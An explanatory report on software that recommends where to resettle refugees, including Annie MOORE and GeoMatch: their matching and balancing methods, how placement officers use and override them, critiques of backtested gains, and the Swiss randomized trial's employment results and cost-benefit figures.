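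A price of 0.20 could come from a two-in-three chance, when family 1 arrives, that a family like family 2 will follow. If one does, it loses 0.30 by not getting X, the difference between 0.40 and 0.10; otherwise, nothing is lost. The expected loss is therefore two-thirds of 0.30, or 0.20. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any price between 0.05 and 0.30 would lead to the same two placements.

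The program estimates the value of an opening at each office by simulating the rest of the year, using cases drawn at random from the previous six months of arrivals. It solves the matching problem for these simulated cases and calculates how much the best total would fall if a given office had one fewer opening. It repeats this for several simulated futures and averages the results. Solving the matching problem once per future gives the values for all offices, so the method runs in a few seconds. Using nine futures instead of one improved the result by less than half a percent of the best possible total.

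Ahani and colleagues compared the methods with the best total possible in hindsight, which a planner could reach only by knowing every arrival in advance. They report that assigning a value to each opening achieved over 98 percent of this total, while greedy approaches achieved under 90 percent. The greedy method did slightly better than that in their year-by-year results. In the simplest version of the test, it reached between 89 and 92 percent in five of the six fiscal years from 2014 to 2019, which was 50 to 100 jobs a year short of the best total. In 2018 it reached 99 percent and matched the other method, because HIAS received fewer than half as many refugees as its offices could take, so hardly any openings were scarce.

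These percentages compare sums of predicted scores, which the researchers treated as true for the test. They are good evidence that the method uses openings well if the predictions are right, but they don't measure how many refugees found work.

Unlike the greedy method, the pricing method also needs a forecast of how many people will arrive. HIAS set its offices' capacities at 110 percent of the number of refugees the government told it to expect, so the forecast was that arrivals would fill about 91 percent of the openings. In fiscal 2017 they filled only 65 percent of the original capacity. The program held back good openings for people who never came, and it reached about 95 percent of the best total. With the government's revised figures, it would have reached 97 percent.

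Underestimating arrivals does more damage than overestimating them. In fiscal 2016 the program expected about 3,770 refugees and 4,150 came, so the best offices were full by the time the last few hundred arrived. To allow for bad forecasts, Ahani and colleagues tried simulating different numbers of future arrivals, but this helped only a little, and it made the results worse when the forecast was accurate. They suggest that agency staff, who follow politics and crises abroad, may predict arrivals better than a model trained on a few past years. Such judgment would have been useful in fiscal 2026, when the American refugee ceiling more than doubled partway through the year.

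### The rule used in Switzerland

The Swiss version of GeoMatch also simulates future arrivals, but it counts how often each location is the best choice for the current case across the simulations, instead of putting a value on each location's remaining places. It recommends the location with the highest count. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, call this the minimum-discord rule, where "discord" means disagreement with the choice that a planner who knew the future would make.

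When a case arrives, the program samples from past arrivals to simulate several possible sets of future cases. Bansak and Paulson used ten. For each set, the program finds the best assignment of the current case and the simulated ones to the remaining openings, and records where the current case went. If it went to Bern in seven of the ten simulations and to Zurich in three, the program recommends Bern. It then subtracts one opening from Bern and repeats the process for the next case.

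The rule counts how often a place comes out best but ignores the margin. Suppose Zurich is better by 0.01 in six of ten futures, and Bern is better by 0.30 in the other four. The rule recommends Zurich, even though Bern is better by about 0.11 on average. A pricing method would choose Bern. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge this limit but found that the two approaches performed about equally well on their data. They prefer the counting rule partly because it is easier to explain to officials. That is a reasonable argument, since a government agency has to defend the tool.

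The researchers tested the rule on 1,175 free cases that Global Refuge had placed in 2016. It achieved 95 percent of the highest total predicted employment possible in hindsight. A greedy method reached 81 percent, the agency's actual placements 69 percent, and random placement 67 percent. The agency's staff weren't trying to maximize employment, so their result is little evidence of how well they did their job. When the researchers shuffled the arrival dates so that the mix of people no longer changed over the year, the rule reached 99.5 percent. Most of the 5 percent shortfall therefore came from changes in who was arriving.

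The 95 percent here and the 98 percent for Annie MOORE aren't directly comparable, because the HIAS test also included refugees with relatives in the country, whom every method had to send to the same places. Including them raises all the percentages and narrows the gaps between methods, which may also explain why greedy placement did better in that test.

The Swiss quotas by canton and nationality restricted the rule much more than the constraints in the American test. The program could also fill only half the trial's openings, because the researchers reserved the other half for the comparison group. In the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, it had about two openings in three and a half years. A larger pool would offer more chances to swap families between cantons, and Bansak and colleagues expect a system covering all free cases to find better matches.

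### Spreading arrivals over the year

An annual limit doesn't prevent too many refugees from being sent to one place at once. Refugees from the same country often arrive close together after a war or a change in policy, and because they have similar characteristics, the software tends to send them to the same place. The local office may then have far too much work for two months and none for the next three.

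Bansak and Paulson measured this by treating each office as a queue that handles cases at a steady rate. Under the minimum-discord rule, the average office was idle about 18 percent of the time and had more than 15 cases waiting the rest of the time. Even the assignment that was best in hindsight produced uneven queues, so a better forecast wouldn't solve the problem.

Their solution is to subtract a penalty for waiting from the employment score. The penalty is the number of cases the agency is expected to place during the wait, multiplied by a weight called γ (gamma). Suppose an office can handle one case for every ten that the agency places, and two cases are already there. The next case will wait while the agency places about 19 others. With γ at 0.005, the penalty is 0.095, and a score of 0.40 at that office becomes about 0.31. The family will still go there if the office suits them much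 better than the alternatives.

With this setting, the share of time that offices had no work fell by 76 percent and the number of waiting cases by 88 percent, while total predicted employment fell by 2 percent. This seems a very good trade, and the real loss may be even smaller, because the predictions don't account for how busy an office is, and an overloaded office will probably be worse at helping people find jobs. *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024) also makes the help that refugees need after placement part of the matching problem. In a test on 3,819 cases that an American agency placed across 45 offices in 2015, the paper's method did better than both the agency's practice and earlier algorithms.

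Balancing also helps when arrival forecasts are wrong. If arrivals suddenly stop in June, a program that has filled some places and left others empty can't move anyone, so the final distribution will be far from what the authorities wanted. Keeping to the right proportions all year avoids this problem. The Swiss pilot used the version without balancing and dealt with uncertain numbers by revising the capacities during the year.

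Balancing also helps future predictions, because a model can learn about a place only from the people who go there. If the software always sends young Afghans to the same few cantons, the records will soon have little recent information on how young Afghans do elsewhere. Bansak and Paulson ran the last 500 cases of 2016 through the software 100 times in random order, with and without balancing. On average, each case went to about 13 different places with balancing and about eight without it.

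### Small places and old records

GeoMatch's separate models work well for places that have received many refugees, but small places don't have enough records. *CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) reports about 50 to 4,000 past cases per location. A few lucky job offers will skew the predictions of a model trained on 50 people. A single model for the whole country has plenty of data, but it tends to blur the differences between places, which the optimizer relies on to choose among them. Annie MOORE's developers compromised by pooling data from the smaller offices.

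Jain and colleagues propose correcting a national model for each place with a second model, which is trained on the national model's errors there and in a few other places with similar errors. Suppose the national model gives a woman a score of 0.30 in a small canton. If people like her have done 0.05 better than the national model predicted, both there and in three other cantons, her corrected score is 0.35.

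To decide which places to group with a small canton, the program first trains a correction model for each place on 80 percent of the records. It then tests which combination of these models best predicts the errors in the remaining 20 percent of the canton's records, giving more weight to places with more records. The grouped places don't have to be neighbors or have similar populations. If no other place improves the prediction, the canton's correction is based only on its own records.

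The method made smaller errors than the alternatives, including the type of model used in the Swiss pilot, on five datasets, one of them from the Swiss asylum system. It was also better at identifying the people who would do best in each location, which matters more for optimizing placements than average accuracy does. But the comparison used past records, and the researchers kept the original type of model throughout the Swiss trial so they could evaluate one consistent system. Nobody has yet shown that the improvement leads to more jobs.

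Grouping places doesn't shorten the three-year wait for complete Swiss results, so the models in use in January 2020 could be trained only on data from people placed by about the beginning of 2017. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) examines one way around such a wait, using records of asylum seekers in the 35 Dutch labor market regions. The aim there was to raise employment after two years, which was about 14 percent, but more recent arrivals had only one-year results. Using these results helped because they were a good substitute for two-year results, and because the relationship between people, places and jobs had changed enough over time to make newer records valuable. The advantage disappeared when the researchers altered the data to weaken the link between one-year and two-year employment and to increase the change over time.

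The Swiss trial didn't use early results in this way. For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the software could hardly distinguish between the cantons in the top half of its rankings, which made up most of its recommendations. One-year results would have brought pandemic data into the models two years sooner. They might also have made predictions less accurate for 2022, when restaurants and hotels were hiring again.

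## What does the placement officer see and do?

Placement officers see very little of this calculation. The screen at HIAS shows a batch of families arranged under local offices, with a forecast of how many people will find work. Swiss officers saw the name of one canton, and Dutch staff see a list of three regions. In every version, officers can choose a different place, but HIAS's screen is the only one known to show how the change would affect the forecast. Staff also do a lot of the work before anyone opens the program, deciding which cases go into it and keeping the information about each place up to date.

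### The weekly meeting at HIAS

Every week, staff from the nine American agencies met to divide up the refugees whom the government had cleared for arrival. They took turns picking cases from a shared pool, and each agency had to consider its own network. HIAS, for example, had little reason to pick a family whose language none of its offices could support. HIAS's staff then placed their cases one at a time.

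HIAS resettled 2,038 people in fiscal 2017, or about 39 a week. Most had relatives in the country, which usually determined where they would go. The developers' data for that year include 329 free cases, or about six a week, in which staff could choose the location. To choose, they had to remember what each of the 20 offices could support. Trapp and colleagues blame this mental overload for some placements that didn't meet a family's needs or that overburdened the local office.

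Annie MOORE changed only what happens after the meeting. The agencies still divided the cases among themselves by taking turns.

### What Annie MOORE shows

Annie MOORE runs in a web browser. *Refugee Resettlement via Analytics* (INFORMS, 2019), an article by Andrew Trapp, one of the developers, describes the software's two main screens. On the first, Load Data, an officer chooses the settings and clicks Run Matching. The settings include the rules on language, nationality, large families and single parents, which staff can switch on or off.

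The second screen, View Results, shows each office as a blue tile, with a green tile underneath for every case the program would send there. The number of refugees expected to find work appears near the top. A case tile gives the family's language, nationality and other details, and an office tile lists the kinds of support available. Clicking a tile opens a fuller description.

Each office tile also has arrows for raising or lowering its capacity. An officer who hears that housing is short in one city could use them to send fewer people there for a while. Officers have less freedom to raise capacity, because the government approves each office's number for the year and an agency can exceed it by only 10 percent without asking for approval again. Agencies also try to fill at least 90 percent of the approved number.

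To change a placement, the officer drags the case tile to another office. The family's score and the total at the top update immediately, and the tile turns gray to show that the arrangement is no longer the one the program calculated. If the new office can't support the family, the tile turns red and shows an exclamation mark. Holding the pointer over the mark lists the needs that the office can't meet. The officer can still choose that office after seeing the warning, even where the rules would prevent the program from doing so. For example, the optimizer never sends a family to an office without the right language support while that rule is on.

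Tiles for cases that have to be placed together have an icon. When the officer points at it, yellow borders appear around the related cases, or around the office for the area where a relative already lives.

Staff can also keep a case in its assigned place by clicking a lock on the case tile. If they run the matching again, the program keeps the locked cases where they are and rearranges the others in the remaining places. Trapp and colleagues call this perhaps the tool's most important feature. It lets an officer place the hard-to-place families by hand first and leave the rest to the program, or start from the program's arrangement and correct it one family at a time. Staff who dislike a match can always choose a place themselves, according to Samber in *New Software Does the Hard Work in Placing Refugees*, an article on HIAS's own website.

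In the invented case of Omar and Rima, the software recommends office E, but the officer chooses D because it has a ground-floor apartment. When the officer drags the family's tile from E to D, the total number of expected jobs falls by 0.05. The officer then locks the tile and runs the matching again. Six places at E are now open, and if another family would do better there than at its current office, the program moves that family and recovers some of the 0.05.

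An officer at HIAS can therefore try a change and see how it affects the total, which a single family's file doesn't show. But the total covers only the cases on the screen, so in the original version, which these accounts describe, it left out any loss to later arrivals. It also counts only jobs, so the screen shows the move to D as a small loss and leaves out the benefit of the ground-floor apartment.

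### What GeoMatch replaced at Global Refuge

Global Refuge had affiliates in more than 50 American cities, so its matching problem was bigger than HIAS's. A group of staff met every week to review new cases and spent many hours matching them to sites by hand, consulting several spreadsheets. Whenever a site changed something, one employee printed new pages for everyone's binders, and somebody then had to remember to update the charts.

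The staff also kept a running tally of how many cases they had sent to each site, though its accuracy depended on the last person's entry. They tried to allow for families who were still on their way, since a site that receives too many cases in a short time can't look after them properly.

GeoMatch replaced both the binders and the tally. The Immigration Policy Lab showed staff a prototype in 2022, and together they tested it and looked for missing features before it launched in April 2023. The program reads the agency's database. An officer presses a button and sees the details of the case, the sites available for it, and a recommendation that accounts for the placements already made and the cases still to come. Staff can add new information by hand.

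The first version of the software did not yet include employment recommendations, so it suggested sites to officers based on whether they had the right services and weren't too busy. Stanford Impact Labs describes a fuller tool that gives each location an "impact score" for the family's chance of success. This may be a later version or just the general design.

The lab built the program by documenting how the staff already worked, including habits that nobody had written down. Mia Thiam, a program officer at the agency, recalled that the tool needed "a lot of if-then situations". Some of the program's recommendations therefore reflect the staff's own judgment, turned into rules. This probably makes the recommendations easier for experienced officers to accept, but a habit with no good reason behind it could also end up in the software.

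### One canton on a Swiss screen

A Swiss officer started with the case file in the central register. For the trial, the officer checked that the case met the entry conditions, which included having at least one adult, and that nothing tied it to a particular canton. The officer then entered the case into GeoMatch, a program separate from the register, which displayed one canton. The officer could accept that canton or choose another, and officers who chose another wrote a short explanation.

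During the trial, officers saw a canton chosen by either the optimizer or a random draw, and they didn't know which. The screen was otherwise the same for both groups. Bansak and colleagues mention only a canton, and officers probably didn't see employment scores, since a low score would have suggested a random recommendation. Unlike an officer at HIAS, a Swiss officer without these scores couldn't compare the recommended canton with the next-best one or see how much worse off an override would leave other refugees.

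Officers were supposed to identify family ties and medical needs before entering a case. When they cited one of these to explain an override, they were probably correcting a screening mistake rather than disagreeing about where the person would find work.

The tool was a small part of the job. Officers entered 2,096 cases between January 2020 and June 2023, or about 50 a month for the whole country. Only about a third of adult allocations in the fast-track procedure were free cases, so officers placed most people in that procedure without the tool. They also handled Ukrainians with temporary protection, who were not part of the trial. The trial records begin when an officer enters a case, so they can't show how many free cases officers left out by mistake.

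### Three regions on a Dutch list

Staff at COA, the Dutch reception agency, choose a region first and then a municipality within it. Under a policy that began in 2016, an employee interviewed each refugee and wrote a recommendation for a region. The government described the criteria in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Podt (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris Justitie en Veiligheid* (2023), a record of written questions in the Dutch parliament. COA treats four "hard" criteria as decisive:

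- a parent, child or other first-degree relative in the area
- a contract for at least eight hours of work a week
- a place on a course of study
- medical or psychological treatment in a particular municipality that requires at least four visits a year

The "soft" criteria include education, work experience, ambitions, and friends or contacts in the region. COA followed 79 percent of the regional recommendations in 2022, just short of its 80 percent target. So even before GeoMatch, about one in five refugees went somewhere other than where COA's staff had advised.

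Alajak and colleagues describe how GeoMatch fits into this procedure. After the interview, but before writing a recommendation, the employee receives three regions from the program. The employee can add up to three more, and a different person then picks one region from the combined list. The refugee has no direct part in this last step.

*Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, describes a slightly different procedure. One COA employee reviews the program's three regions, considers where the refugee has contacts and would like to live, and makes the decision. If the employee chooses another region, the reason must be recorded. The entry dates from August 2024, and the procedure may have changed before the later documents were written, or the entry may leave out a step. In both accounts, people have more to do than they did in the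 Swiss procedure, because someone has to choose when the program lists three regions.

The register also lists the data that GeoMatch uses in the Netherlands: gender, marital status, date of birth, country of origin, native language, education and work experience. Alajak and colleagues found that experience in particular industries had much less influence on the predictions than age did. An interviewer who thinks a refugee's trade should determine where they are placed may therefore have to add a region on that basis.

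The staff can't see how much each fact counted. The lab's technical documentation has charts showing this for every region, but COA and the lab agreed not to show them to users because they thought looking too closely at individual predictions would give an incomplete picture of COA's goals. That reasoning has some merit, since an arrangement that is good overall can include a second-best region for some refugees. But without the charts, staff have little to say to a refugee who asks why a region is on the list.

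GeoMatch doesn't help choose the municipality. For that decision, COA considers each municipality's quota, an even spread within the region, and what staff know about the municipalities, according to Volkshuisvesting Nederland (2024). COA does not consider ethnicity or religion. Flexwonen's *Uitgebreide handreiking Huisvesting vergunninghouders* (2016), a housing guide, describes regional coordinators at COA who made these matches from their own knowledge of the refugees and the area. Housing is often the obstacle because many refugees are single, and every municipality has more single refugees than suitable homes, whichever region the program suggests.

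### How much time do the tools save?

All the published claims that the tools save time come from people who built, funded or adopted them. The most specific is in HIAS (2020), a letter about Annie MOORE from the agency's president to an OECD innovation committee. It quotes Karen Monken, the director responsible for placement before arrival.

| Claim | Who makes it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent less time on routine matching | Karen Monken, a user at HIAS, which helped develop the tool | HIAS |
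| Work that took as long as eight hours now takes 30 minutes | A feature on GeoMatch by one of its funders | Stanford Impact Labs |
| Checks on unusual needs take minutes, on one screen | Helen Pursel, a manager at Global Refuge | Immigration Policy Lab, the developer |

None of these claims comes with a before-and-after measurement. Monken's figure is hard to interpret because refugee arrivals were falling sharply. American admissions dropped by more than half between fiscal 2017 and 2018, and the letter describes arrivals in 2019 as very low. Placement staff would have spent fewer hours on matching even with the old method, although Monken may have meant the time per case.

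The eight hours at Global Refuge is the longest the work used to take, not the average. It could be one person's day or the combined time of several people in a meeting. Thiam mentions five people in the placement meeting, so a meeting of just over an hour and a half would take eight hours of staff time. A large time saving is still plausible, because looking up services in binders and spreadsheets is slow and a database does it in seconds. The exact figures are much less certain.

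The Swiss tool probably didn't save time, because officers there had no long search to shorten and GeoMatch added a step in a separate program. Bansak and colleagues count the officers' time as an extra cost. They assume 50 Swiss francs per adult for that time, computing, maintenance and routine monitoring. The Dutch procedure keeps the interview and the employee's own suggestions, so any time saved there is likely to be small.

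### Which work stays with people?

At the American agencies, the software handles tasks that depend on facts already in a database. It checks whether a site supports a language, counts the places left and, at HIAS, compares job prospects. Staff used to check languages and count places by hand, but they had no systematic way to compare job prospects, so the program added that to the job.

People still have to supply the software's data. With GeoMatch, Global Refuge no longer has to do the printing, but someone at each affiliate has to report every change in what the site can offer. An office also decides how many refugees it can offer to take, the government approves that capacity, and HIAS staff adjust it from week to week.

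Staff still handle the hard cases, and the agencies present this as a main benefit. Monken said she used the time she saved to find the best possible placements for families with serious medical conditions. A program can list the sites near a suitable hospital, but an officer may still need to phone the local office to ask whether the hospital is taking new patients or an accessible apartment is free that month. As the software handles more of the simple placements, officers spend a larger share of their day on cases like these.

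The tools also create new work. Somebody has to retrain the models as new employment records come in. COA plans to check every month how good and how fast the recommendations are, how many of them staff follow, and whether they lead to discrimination. The discrimination check uses data on ethnicity and religion, which, according to the register, are not used to develop the algorithm. COA also plans to use the recorded reasons for overrides to improve the program, so the explanation a Dutch employee has to write when rejecting all three regions may affect later recommendations.

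## Do the recommendations get more refugees into work?

Until September 2026, every published estimate of how much these tools raise employment came from a backtest on past records, according to Bansak and colleagues. The Swiss trial was the first randomized comparison of real placements. The employment gain was less than half of what the Swiss backtest had predicted, but the trial is still the best evidence that the tools help.

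### What the backtests predicted

The 2018 *Science* paper by Kirk Bansak and his colleagues reported backtests for Switzerland and the United States. The Swiss backtest covered working-age people with subsidiary protection who arrived in 2013. Of these, 15 percent had a job at the end of the third calendar year after arrival. The models, trained on earlier arrivals, predicted that optimized placements would have raised this to 26 percent.

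The American backtest covered free cases that Global Refuge placed in the year to September 2016. About 34 percent of these refugees had work 90 days after arrival, and the models predicted that optimized placements would have raised this to 47 percent. The 2021 paper on Annie MOORE predicted a gain in employment of about 32 percent for HIAS, which would have meant work for about 50 more of the 498 adults who arrived in 2017.

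All three gains are between 10 and 13 percentage points. As relative increases, they are 73 percent in Switzerland, 39 percent at Global Refuge and 32 percent at HIAS. The Swiss percentage is so high mainly because few people in that group had jobs to begin with.

### How a backtest can find gains that don't exist

These backtests used the same models to choose the placements and to estimate how well they would work out. Bansak and Paulson also took the predicted scores as given when they compared ways of handling arrivals over time.

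This exposes the result to the winner's curse, in which the optimizer tends to pick places that the model has overrated. Suppose a refugee has a 30 percent chance of finding work in each of two towns, but the model's estimate for each town is equally likely to be 25 or 35 percent. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 35 percent, so the average estimate for the chosen town is 32.5 percent. The backtest shows a gain of 2.5 points, although the refugee's chances haven't changed. With ten towns to choose from, the false gain is almost five points.

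*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* measures how large this error can get. The researchers simulated refugees resembling those in the American backtest, 33,000 to train the models and 1,000 to place in 43 locations. Each refugee's chance of a job depended half on the person and half on the place. A better place helped every refugee equally, so with every location full, no arrangement could beat random placement. The method from the *Science* paper still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent.

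The usual checks didn't reveal the false gains. The models predicted employment accurately for new people, and their predicted probabilities matched the share who found work. The developers of Annie MOORE had also tested their results by retraining the model on resampled records, but in the simulation, large false gains remained after this test for their type of model.

Some of the error comes from techniques that keep a model from fitting chance patterns. Suppose an agency has sent nearly everyone to town B, and schooling helps people find work equally in towns A and B. There are too few records from A to show whether schooling helps everywhere or only in B. A model with a penalty on large weights may therefore attribute part of the benefit to schooling in general and part to schooling in B specifically. It will then recommend B for people with more schooling and A for people with less,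 and predict a gain from doing so. Testing the model on new records won't reveal the error, because they also come mostly from B, where its forecasts are accurate. A second model trained on different records will probably make the same mistake.

The simulation shows that this kind of backtest can indicate a large gain even when there is none, so the gains of 10 to 13 points are weak evidence by themselves. The paper acknowledges that the simulation doesn't prove that GeoMatch or Annie MOORE fails to raise employment.

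A backtest also leaves out what happens after the calculation. Officers may reject recommendations, families may move away, and two refugees sent to the same town may compete for one job. The economy can change between the years in the training data and the years when refugees look for work.

### Checking the American backtest against real outcomes

The critics sent their objections privately to both teams before publishing them. In response, the GeoMatch team re-estimated the gain in the Global Refuge data, using methods that rely less on the model or not at all (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*).

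They used the fact that staff had sent some refugees, by coincidence, to the same place the algorithm would have chosen. For these people the outcome under the algorithm's placement is known. Inverse probability weighting, or IPW, estimates the employment rate from them alone:

(Σᵢ mᵢ · yᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ (Σᵢ mᵢ / πᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if the agency sent person i where the algorithm would have, and 0 otherwise. yᵢ is 1 if the person found work, and πᵢ is the chance that the agency would send the person to that place. Dividing by πᵢ gives more weight to people in places that received few refugees, because coincidental matches there are rare.

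The method avoids the winner's curse but can be very imprecise. Suppose only three refugees match. Two went to an office that takes 10 percent of arrivals, so each has a weight of 10, and one of them found work. The third went to an office that takes 2 percent, so that person has a weight of 50. The estimate is 60/70, or 86 percent, if the third person found work, and 10/70, or 14 percent, if not.

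The researchers also used two versions of a combined method, which starts with the model's predictions and corrects them using the errors the model made on the matching refugees. They applied all the methods to the original data and to a newer dataset covering all of 2016. They varied how they estimated the agency's placement probabilities, whether they grouped small offices and, in the newer data, whether the program had data on the year's arrivals in advance. The table shows the range of estimated gains in percentage points.

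| Method | Original data (33.7% employed) | All of 2016 (34.2% employed) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 12.5 to 13.2 | 6.5 to 8.4 |
| Real outcomes only (IPW) | 13.0 to 20.7 | 1.6 to 17.8 |
| Predictions corrected with real outcomes | 9.6 to 17.5 | 7.1 to 19.7 |

All 30 estimates that used real outcomes were positive, and they weren't consistently lower than the model's own estimates. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse doesn't explain the 2018 result. But six of the 30 confidence intervals extend below zero. The smallest estimate, 1.6 points, has an interval from −7.7 to 10.9. The estimates also come from overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 30 separate studies would be.

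In the newer data, the methods that use real outcomes mostly suggest that placing cases one at a time did better than placing the whole year's cases at once, with every arrival known in advance. This is probably noise, since a program that knows who is coming should usually do at least as well as one that doesn't. The model's own predictions favor placing all the cases at once, as expected.

The critics show that the penalties and similar techniques can create false differences between places in the forecasts. The GeoMatch team thinks that in its models they mostly shrank real differences, which would make the forecasts too cautious. Both can happen, but the Global Refuge data fit the GeoMatch team's explanation better. The reanalysis also assumes that staff placed free cases without regard to their job prospects. The researchers say the data and conversations with the agency support this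 assumption. The reanalysis is reasonable evidence that better matching would have helped these refugees, but it can't establish whether the gain would have been two points or 20.

### How the Swiss trial worked

The Swiss trial ran from January 2020 to June 2023. A random draw with equal odds decided whether an officer saw the canton the optimizer recommended or one chosen at random. The draw came after the officer had judged the case eligible, so nobody could steer promising refugees into one group.

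The trial was double-blind, so neither the officers nor the refugees knew whether a recommendation was optimized or random. If officers had known, they might have trusted the optimized recommendations more or tried harder to correct the random ones. The employment data came from employers' reports in the federal register, so no researcher or official had to judge whether a placement had succeeded.

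The two groups had equal quotas for cantons and nationalities. If a canton had 20 slots for Afghans, for example, ten were for optimized cases and ten for the comparison group. The two groups therefore went to the cantons in almost identical proportions, with no canton's share differing by more than 0.8 percentage points. Since the software could not send more of the optimized group to the cantons with the most jobs, any gain had to come from which people it sent to each canton.

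The researchers analyzed the first 2,000 cases with three years of complete records, of which 1,001 had optimized recommendations and 999 did not. The adults were 28 on average when they arrived, and 16 percent were women. Just over half came from Afghanistan and about a quarter from Turkey. The two groups were very similar at the start, and the researchers lost track of 2.5 percent of the adults in the comparison group and 2.3 percent in the group with recommendations.

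### How much more did people work?

The main outcome was the share of the first 36 months in which the adults in a case had a job. This was 22.3 percent in the comparison group, or about eight months. It was 2.2 percentage points higher in the optimized group, or about 24 extra days of employment. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33 points, or from about half a day to a month and a half.

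This intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as the computer drew them, including the roughly 3 percent of cases that officers placed somewhere other than the displayed canton. Of the comparison cases, 8.5 percent happened to go to the canton GeoMatch would have recommended. Adjusting for both gives an effect of 2.5 points for cases that went to the GeoMatch canton because of the draw.

The table gives the main results from Bansak and colleagues. The last column shows which analyses they had committed to before receiving the employment data.

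| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference in points | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 | Planned main outcome |
| The same, counting each adult equally | 21.4% | +1.95 | −0.10 to 4.01 | Supporting check |
| Share of months in work, placed 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.11 to 6.68 | Not planned |
| Any adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.10 to 9.25 | Not planned |
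| Any adult ever worked in three years | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.61 to 6.13 | Planned secondary outcome |
| Any adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.50 to 9.64 | Not planned |
| Any adult had an open-ended contract at three years | 34.7% | +4.5 | 0.46 to 8.44 | Not planned |

The main result only just excludes zero. Other ways of adjusting for differences between the groups give effects between 2.2 and 2.4 points, always with an interval that starts just above zero. Counting each adult equally, so that a couple has twice the weight of a single person, gives 1.95 points and an interval that starts just below zero. These results are practically the same and should be interpreted the same way, even though one interval includes zero. The average effect over the whole trial was probably positive, but it may have been very small.

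### More lasting jobs, mostly later on

The two groups did about equally well in the first year, when refugees in the comparison group had a job in only 7 percent of months. The optimized group did better after that. In the 36th month, its share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher, or about one extra case for every 19 that received an optimized recommendation.

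The software probably did more to help people keep jobs than to get a first one. The share of cases in which anyone had ever worked rose by only 2.3 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. The share with a single job lasting at least six months rose by 5.6 points. The first adult in a case found work about three weeks sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. A gain in steady jobs makes sense, since the software's goal was to maximize the share of months in work. But the researchers chose the measures of lasting work after writing their plan, so another trial needs to confirm these results.

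The researchers also checked whether the average hid a gain for a few people and losses for everyone else. They compared the share of cases in each group with 12 months of work or less, then did the same for every other number of months. At almost every cutoff, the share was smaller in the optimized group. The largest gap was 5.4 percentage points, which would be unlikely if the groups had the same distribution (p = 0.035). Among cases from 2022 and 2023, 34.4 percent of the optimized group had no work in three years, compared with 39.0 percent of the comparison group.

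A second test checked whether the comparison group did better at any level of employment. The largest gap in its favor was 0.7 points, well within what chance would produce. This is consistent with optimized recommendations improving outcomes across the range, but doesn't prove that they did. Some individuals may still have done worse than they would have under the old procedure. The trial can't identify them, because nobody can observe the same person in two cantons.

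### Why did it fail in the first two years?

The gain came almost entirely from refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, whose share of months in work rose by 3.9 percentage points. The effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021 was close to zero.

Bansak and colleagues blame COVID-19, which reached Switzerland a few weeks after the trial began. The government closed shops and restaurants in March 2020 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in February 2022. Refugees placed in 2020 spent 99 percent of their first year in this period, compared with 56 percent for those placed in 2021 and 1 percent for those placed in 2022. Restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs, hired very few people for much of that time.

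The models had learned from data on refugees who arrived before the pandemic. If a canton with many hotels used to be a good place for young men with little German to find work, the software would keep recommending it for them after the hotels had closed. Statisticians call this distribution shift, a change in the world that makes patterns from old data less reliable. Retraining the models couldn't solve the problem quickly because complete results took three years to arrive.

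GeoMatch's rankings support this explanation. They barely distinguished between the top cantons in 2020 and 2021, but in the later years a higher ranking was associated with more work. However, these comparisons use the same refugees as the trial's main result, so they partly restate the pattern they are meant to explain.

The pandemic doesn't seem to have reduced the total amount of work very much over three years. The comparison group averaged 22.3 percent both for the whole trial and for the 2022 and 2023 cases, so the earlier cases must have averaged about the same. If COVID explains the difference, it must have changed which cantons suited which refugees, not just made jobs scarcer.

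The 4.6-point difference between the two periods could also be partly chance. Its p-value was 0.039 after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without the adjustment. The researchers had warned in their plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, which makes the pandemic a more credible explanation than one invented afterward, but they hadn't committed to comparing these particular years. A reasonable guess at the tool's effect in ordinary times is 3.9 points, but 2.2 points is the safer estimate of the effect it had.

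The early years also show a problem with backtests. The model predicted a gain in both periods, but the trial found none in the early years. Anyone relying on the model's predictions in 2021 would have thought the tool was working.

### What the gain is worth

The researchers estimate that each extra month of work is worth CHF 1,950 to the government. (A Swiss franc was worth about 1.20 US dollars in September 2026.) CHF 1,500 of the CHF 1,950 is federal support the government no longer has to pay the canton. Another CHF 375 comes from the worker's and employer's social security contributions, and CHF 75 from income tax. The last two figures assume monthly pay of CHF 2,932, the average among employed asylum seekers and refugees in 2023.

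The calculation for each adult with an optimized recommendation is short:

- 1.95 percent of 36 months is 0.70 extra months of work.
- 0.70 × CHF 1,950 = CHF 1,365 in benefits to the government.
- CHF 1,365 − CHF 50 = CHF 1,315 after the cost of running the tool.
- CHF 1,365 ÷ CHF 50 is about 27, so each franc brings back about 27.

The net benefit would be about CHF 1.3 million for 1,000 adults. This excludes the wages that refugees keep, so the benefit to society could be larger.

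The benefit would be more than twice the cost even if the tool cost CHF 500 per adult to run, rather than the assumed CHF 50. At CHF 50, less than one extra day of employment per adult would cover the cost.

The size of the employment gain matters much more. The 27-to-1 ratio is based on the estimate that counts each adult equally, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. The government would lose about CHF 120 per adult at the lower end of the interval and gain about CHF 2,765 at the upper end, a range the single ratio does not show.

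The value of a month's work is also uncertain. Federal support generally stops when a refugee aged 25 or older earns more than CHF 600 a month, but it continues for younger refugees. For someone who stays under 25, the only gain is the CHF 450 a month in contributions and tax, so 0.70 months of work is worth CHF 315, still six times the assumed cost. The researchers allow for such exceptions by testing values from CHF 1,500 to CHF 2,500 a month, which give benefits of about 21 to 35 times the cost.

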